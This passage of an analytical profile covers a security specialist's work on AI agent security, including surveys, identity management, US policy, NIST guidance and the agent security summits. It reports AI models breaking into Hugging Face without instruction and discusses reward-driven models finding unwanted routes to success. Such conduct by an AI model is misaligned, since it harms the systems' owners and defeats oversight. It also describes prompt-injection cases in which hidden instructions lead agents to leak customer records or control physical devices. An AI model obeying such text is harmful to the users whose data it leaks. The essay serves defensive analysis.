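Newer surveys suggest she is right about the problem, though vendors paid for most of these too. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity commissioned, 54 per cent of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 15 per cent said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Another Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, found that 82 per cent had discovered at least one unknown agent or workflow in the past year, although 68 per cent claimed high visibility. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 business leaders for the software company AvePoint, 21.1 per cent could not account for unsanctioned agent activity.

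IBM's 2026 study of actual breaches found shadow AI in 43 per cent of security incidents, more than double the year before, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This figure, too, includes more than agents.

The SANS survey of over 500 security professionals is the closest to independent evidence, since SANS sells training and not agent security software. It found that 74 per cent of organisations use agents or automations that need credentials, and that 5 per cent do not know whether they run agentic AI. This shows that agents are widespread, but not how many are unapproved. No survey can fully count unapproved agents, because respondents can only report the ones they have found.

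### The objection from identity management

Much of Underkoffler's programme is ordinary identity and access management, the work of deciding who can log in to what. Okta, which sells software for it, gives nearly the same advice: register every agent, assign it a human owner, grant it the least privilege and log what it does. A consultant could have written most of this about service accounts ten years ago. Shane Barney, security chief at Keeper Security, made a similar complaint about the Entro figures in SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*. He pointed out that attackers had already exploited badly managed machine credentials in well-known breaches such as SolarWinds, and that companies had ignored years of warnings.

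Others who have looked at the question mostly agree. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) concludes that AI magnifies existing identity problems rather than introducing an entirely new paradigm. According to ASIS International, the Australian guidance also places AI security within established frameworks, including identity management.

Zenity replies in *The Right Identity and Privileges Don’t Guarantee the Right Behavior* that permission does not show whether an action was appropriate. An agent might handle a routine support request in one session, then send out other customers' records in the next after reading a hidden instruction in an uploaded file. As with EchoLeak, the credentials are valid throughout, so the access log shows no difference. Underkoffler's slow leak is essentially the same case, and her work on ASI01 is based on the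 same idea.

The reply is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than Zenity implies. If the company gives the agent a credential that opens only the record of the customer who wrote in, the hijacked session cannot reach other customers' records. Identity vendors are also moving towards Zenity's position. Token Security's chief executive, for instance, wants an "intent-based model" that keeps each agent's access within its purpose.

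Some agents need broad access, such as one that compares all of a company's customers to find unpaid bills. Monitoring the behaviour of these agents adds protection that permissions cannot provide. A company with a competent identity team could carry out most of Underkoffler's programme with its existing staff and tools, and pay for monitoring only for the agents whose access it cannot narrow.

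## Policy, standards and the AI safety community

Underkoffler advises companies, but they don't have to follow her advice. Since 2025 she has also asked Congress, federal agencies and the standards institute NIST to set expectations that companies would find harder to ignore.

### OpenPolicy and the Washington meetings

Zenity reached Washington policymakers through OpenPolicy, a company led by Amit Elazari. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes its service as helping smaller organisations that cannot afford lobbyists. OpenPolicy is a venture-backed business, though Underkoffler calls it a coalition, and a company description published by Alice includes a promise of "new revenue opportunities" for clients. According to congress.wiki, OpenPolicy also lobbies Congress and the federal government on cybersecurity, secure AI and post-quantum cryptography (encryption that should withstand quantum computers).

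Besides Zenity and Alice, it works with companies including Knox, which helps software firms sell to the government, and Lasso Security. SplxAI (2025), which tests AI systems by attacking them, announced a partnership in April 2025. Several of these companies would probably gain customers if the government demanded more AI security.

Underkoffler's first trip with OpenPolicy was probably in March 2025. Her account of it for Zenity is undated, but SecuritySenses lists it next to a recap of a 31 March conference. If so, she had joined Zenity about three months before her June post on Washington.

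The group spent two days meeting 11 members of the House and Senate and their staff. In each meeting, the visitors first tried to find out what the office cared about. Some offices wanted to discuss AI agents, others post-quantum cryptography or the security of critical infrastructure. Underkoffler made her usual points about inventories and insider threats, and asked policymakers to consider a baseline security standard for the AI that the US government adopts.

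Underkoffler argued that a standard would speed up adoption. An official who has to approve an AI agent, and has no rule for what counts as safe enough, may find it easiest to refuse. Her argument is plausible, and a rule for federal purchases would also affect private companies that sell to the government. But a minimum standard easily becomes the most that anyone does, and one written in early 2025 would have rested on very little experience with agents. She did not say what the standard should contain beyond basics such as an inventory.

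On 9 and 10 June she returned for what she calls Zenity's second policy trip with OpenPolicy. The group met congressional staff from both parties and officials from NIST and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money and use technology. According to her account for Zenity, the staff and officials wanted real examples of flaws in agents and technical guardrails that would not hold back innovation. She thought the discussion had moved on quickly from general worries about generative AI.

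Two days later, a House Homeland Security subcommittee discussed agents at a hearing. Underkoffler reported that a Microsoft official had supported guardrails that make secure settings the default, which she also recommends. She did not claim any connection to Zenity's meetings.

The US government has since moved in the direction she wanted. The national cybersecurity strategy of March 2026 explicitly covers agentic AI, and Zenity's *From Policy Planning to Agentic Action* reports that agent security is now a priority for the homeland security and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress. But many companies and researchers were pressing the same point, and there is no record that her meetings led to a law, an order or a standard. The same Zenity post also contains the company's most detailed requests to the government, including one for a standard format for registering agents.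 Her colleague Taylor Roberts wrote the post, according to Zenity's *Current Events*.

### Her comments on federal AI policy

Underkoffler has commented on three of the Trump administration's initiatives. The first was an executive order on cybersecurity of 6 June 2025, in which she found two "pivotal directives" for AI: to pay more attention to managing vulnerabilities in AI systems, and to shift the focus from content moderation to technical risk. She repeated the second point in Zenity's video *US Executive Order on America's AI Action Plan*.

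She is right about the first. The order requires the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the director of national intelligence to add flaws in AI software to their existing procedures for handling vulnerabilities. The second is not a directive, because the order does not mention content moderation. The contrast comes from the White House's accompanying fact sheet, which described a move away from "censorship".

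She also wrote that the order called for a review and possible update of two NIST publications, and hoped this would help close the gap in guidance on agents. The order does require work on both, but the work concerns safe patch deployment and secure software development in general, not agents. She noted herself that the order as a whole does not address agents.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. In Zenity's *America’s AI Action Plan*, she welcomed the plan's support for open models, shared test environments and security benchmarks. She called the plan "a mandate to act" for security professionals. She told companies that sell AI that "secure-by-design is no longer optional", and advised buyers to ask where training data came from and whether they could audit the product.

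That is too strong, because the plan sets out what federal agencies should do and does not bind private companies. She also places a new order on exporting American AI under the plan's innovation pillar, while *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, connects it with the part on international diplomacy and security. Another order issued with the plan is a bigger problem for her reading of the June order. She saw the government turning away from content, but less than seven weeks later it set rules for model output by requiring AI systems bought by federal agencies to be free of ideological bias.

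The third initiative was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, according to the department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026). The plan is to combine federal scientific data and the national laboratories' computing power with AI agents that can run experiments. In Zenity's *The Genesis Mission*, Underkoffler objects that putting all this in one place creates "a high-value target", especially for foreign states. She wants the government to protect it as critical national infrastructure.

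She recommends nine controls. Several also appear in her advice to companies, including secure templates for agents, monitoring and logs. Others are specific to science, such as having the platform label data by sensitivity and record its origin as soon as it arrives. She wants this because an attacker can do damage by altering data as well as by stealing it. Quietly changing the measurements in a materials database, for example, could lead a laboratory to spend months on useless experiments.

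This is the most concrete of her policy posts, but one control would be hard to apply. She wants an alert whenever an experiment departs from its intended research objectives. Unexpected behavior by an agent is probably a fault in a payroll department, but in a laboratory it may be a discovery, and a monitor that stopped every surprising line of work would defeat the purpose of the platform. She also doesn't rank the nine controls, which would matter to an agency that couldn't afford them all at once.

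### The Cyber AI Profile

Underkoffler's work with NIST concerns the Cyber AI Profile, guidance on applying the institute's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework, which many organisations use to plan their security, has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), each divided into categories and then individual outcomes. The profile is meant to help organisations prioritise these outcomes when they use AI, defend themselves with AI, or face attackers who have it.

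She attended a workshop on the profile on 3 April 2025 and a four-hour online session with more than 300 participants that summer. She describes both in Zenity's *Why Detection?*, where she disagrees with many of the other participants on one point and offers a theory about another.

Underkoffler noticed that participants in the summer session gave detection much more weight than those in April had. She attributes the change to companies having begun to use agents in earnest. An agent chooses its own route to a goal, so a security team cannot check all its steps in advance and has to watch what it does. She thinks companies will monitor agents better once they treat them more like human users than like ordinary software.

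NIST's own material suggests a smaller change, because detection already received moderate emphasis in April. For that month's workshop, NIST staff reviewed security guidance from organisations such as Google, MITRE and OWASP and scored each category of the framework from 0 to 1 by how much emphasis it received. *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (NIST, 2025) gives the two detection categories 0.4 and 0.5, well below data security at 1.0 but among the top nine of 22 categories. The scores reflect published documents, not the opinions of workshop participants, and NIST intended them only to start discussion.

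The difference in priorities she saw also has a simpler explanation. The summer session was about securing the components of AI systems, while the April workshop also covered AI-enabled attacks and the use of AI for defence. The different topics and participants could have produced different priorities even if nobody had deployed any agents between the two events.

Underkoffler disagreed with most participants about the govern function. When the organisers asked which of its categories AI changes significantly, most chose ones such as risk management strategy. She chose organisational context, which covers an organisation's mission, its legal duties and what its stakeholders expect. She argued that adopting AI involves people, from the board down, who previously had little to do with security strategy. In her view, unless they agree on what the AI is for, what it should earn and how jobs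 will change, the security chief has to write a risk strategy for an undefined project.

If a hospital's board buys an AI agent to reduce the cost of its telephone line, but the security team believes the agent will only search internal documents, the team's risk assessment may be useless, however careful, because it leaves out patients. The April scores also mildly supported Underkoffler's view, at 0.3 for organisational context and 0.1 for risk management strategy.

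Her argument shows that context has to come first, but that is true of any large technology project, and the question was what AI changes. The argument also fits badly with the rest of her work. She calls AI adoption "a top down initiative", yet she warns companies about agents that employees build without telling anyone. A board can agree on every use of AI it knows about and still be unaware of these agents.

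NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025. The draft goes through the framework's outcomes one by one, with a proposed priority and a short explanation for each area of focus, so it would have included detection and organisational context regardless of what Underkoffler said. An entry on credentials recommends giving AI systems unique and traceable identities so that organisations can track their activity. The monitoring she wants depends on such identities.

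The draft contained less on agents. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), comments on the draft showed a need for more, and in May 2026 NIST was considering a separate section on agents, additions throughout, or additions only where agents matter most. The change closest to her point about stakeholders is a proposal in NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) to name the roles responsible for AI security, including senior management and the board. NIST says commenters requested this.

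The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. Underkoffler took part in the process, but there is no sign that she wrote any of the text or that NIST changed it because of her. In May 2026 NIST was still preparing the next draft, and its roadmap included another public workshop before the final version.

### AI safety and AI security

In late summer or early autumn 2025, Underkoffler went to a meetup of New York's AI safety community, whose members try to make AI systems that do what their developers and users intend and do not cause harm. The meetup was probably the evening on "AI Safety vs. AI Security" announced in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up NYC*. She recalls in her post for Zenity that within minutes she was among people "speaking a language I don't understand, but wish I did". Patricia Paskov of the research organisation RAND gave a talk on comparing models with human performance,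 which reminded Underkoffler of security testing.

She became convinced that the security and AI safety fields should work together. She argues that security teams mostly ask what an agent did, following its path through the company's systems and looking for signs of trouble. AI safety deals with why the agent made a particular decision. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log will show the deletion, but the fix depends on whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction or misunderstood an ordinary request to tidy up.

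Her other reason comes from the history of software. For years, security specialists have urged developers to "shift left", meaning to find and fix flaws earlier in development. She thinks this has gone badly, in part because developers and security staff formed separate communities. In her view, AI is young enough to avoid the same split if the people who build models and those who defend them start working together now.

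Zhiqiang Lin, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, draws the line between safety and security differently. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin (2025) writes that safety is about unintended harm and security is about adversaries, and gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, will reveal accidental damage, but an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum. To protect against an attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

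The same holds for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The developer should improve the training if the cause is poor training data, but look at how the chatbot handles input if somebody has manipulated it. Lin warns that confusing the two leads to misdirected research and ineffective policy.

Lin also stresses that the fields are connected, since an attacker who hacks a self-driving car can make it crash, so he might not object to Underkoffler's meetups. But his distinction is clearer than hers, because security investigators routinely ask why and safety researchers spend much of their time establishing what a model does.

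Agents make his distinction harder to apply. When the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, no person had told them to attack it, so by his definition the event was a safety failure. But Hugging Face still needed the defences it would use against any other intruder. A company that finds its database gone does not yet know whether the cause was an attack or an accident. Underkoffler's case is strongest here, because the two groups need different tools but will often have to start on the same incident together.

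### The AI Agent Security Summits

Zenity's research arm runs a conference series called the AI Agent Security Summit. Underkoffler moderated a panel at the first summit, in New York. She remembers it being in April 2025, but Zenity (2025) gives the date as 31 March. Zenity's *The Industry’s First AI Agent Security Summit* lists only one panel, on how large companies can secure agents, so that was presumably hers. The panellists announced beforehand were Walter Haydock of StackAware, Ken Foster of Candescent and Rick Doten of the health insurer Centene.

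In October she hosted the second summit, in San Francisco. She describes it in Zenity's *Reflections from the AI Agent Security Summit in San Francisco* as much less theoretical than the first, because people were now using agents and could look at what went wrong. She gave the same reason for the new interest in detection at NIST.

Two talks particularly impressed Underkoffler. In one, Ben Nassi proposed "promptware" as an umbrella term for attacks that work through a model's input. Researchers first described prompt injection publicly in September 2022 as a way to make a chatbot say things it shouldn't. By 2025 such attacks could affect the physical world, for instance if an assistant that reads a malicious message also controls a door lock. Underkoffler found the case for the new name "incredibly convincing".

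The term "promptware" groups attacks by their method, whereas her OWASP entry groups them by their effect. Tricking a chatbot into writing a rude poem could count as promptware but not as a goal hijack, while misleading a purchasing agent with a false stock level could count as a goal hijack but not as promptware. A security team could use both terms as long as it did not treat them as synonyms.

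Steve Wilson of OWASP's GenAI Security Project told the audience that AI had been trained to play and win games, and that developers who keep rewarding this are building "full-scale predators that will do anything to win". Underkoffler called the analogy "both provocative and true". It is partly true, because developers do reward models for success, and a model may then find a way to succeed that nobody wanted, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. But language models first learn by predicting text, and developers also reward them for refusing harmful requests. Underkoffler did not question Wilson's analogy, which leaves out that part of the training.

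Her part in the 2026 summit seems to have been smaller. She wrote Zenity's preview of the 27 May event in San Francisco (Zenity, 2026), but neither the preview nor Zenity's *AI Agent Security Summit Returns to San Francisco to Address Emerging Threats* (2026) lists her among the first speakers. She may still have moderated or helped to organise the event.

In the preview, Underkoffler promised attendees research that bears on her OWASP work. In it, "prompt hardening", or strengthening a model's instructions against manipulation, stopped all moderate attacks but no sophisticated ones. The only defence that held was a fixed control in the surrounding infrastructure, which is a point in favour of limiting what agents can do.
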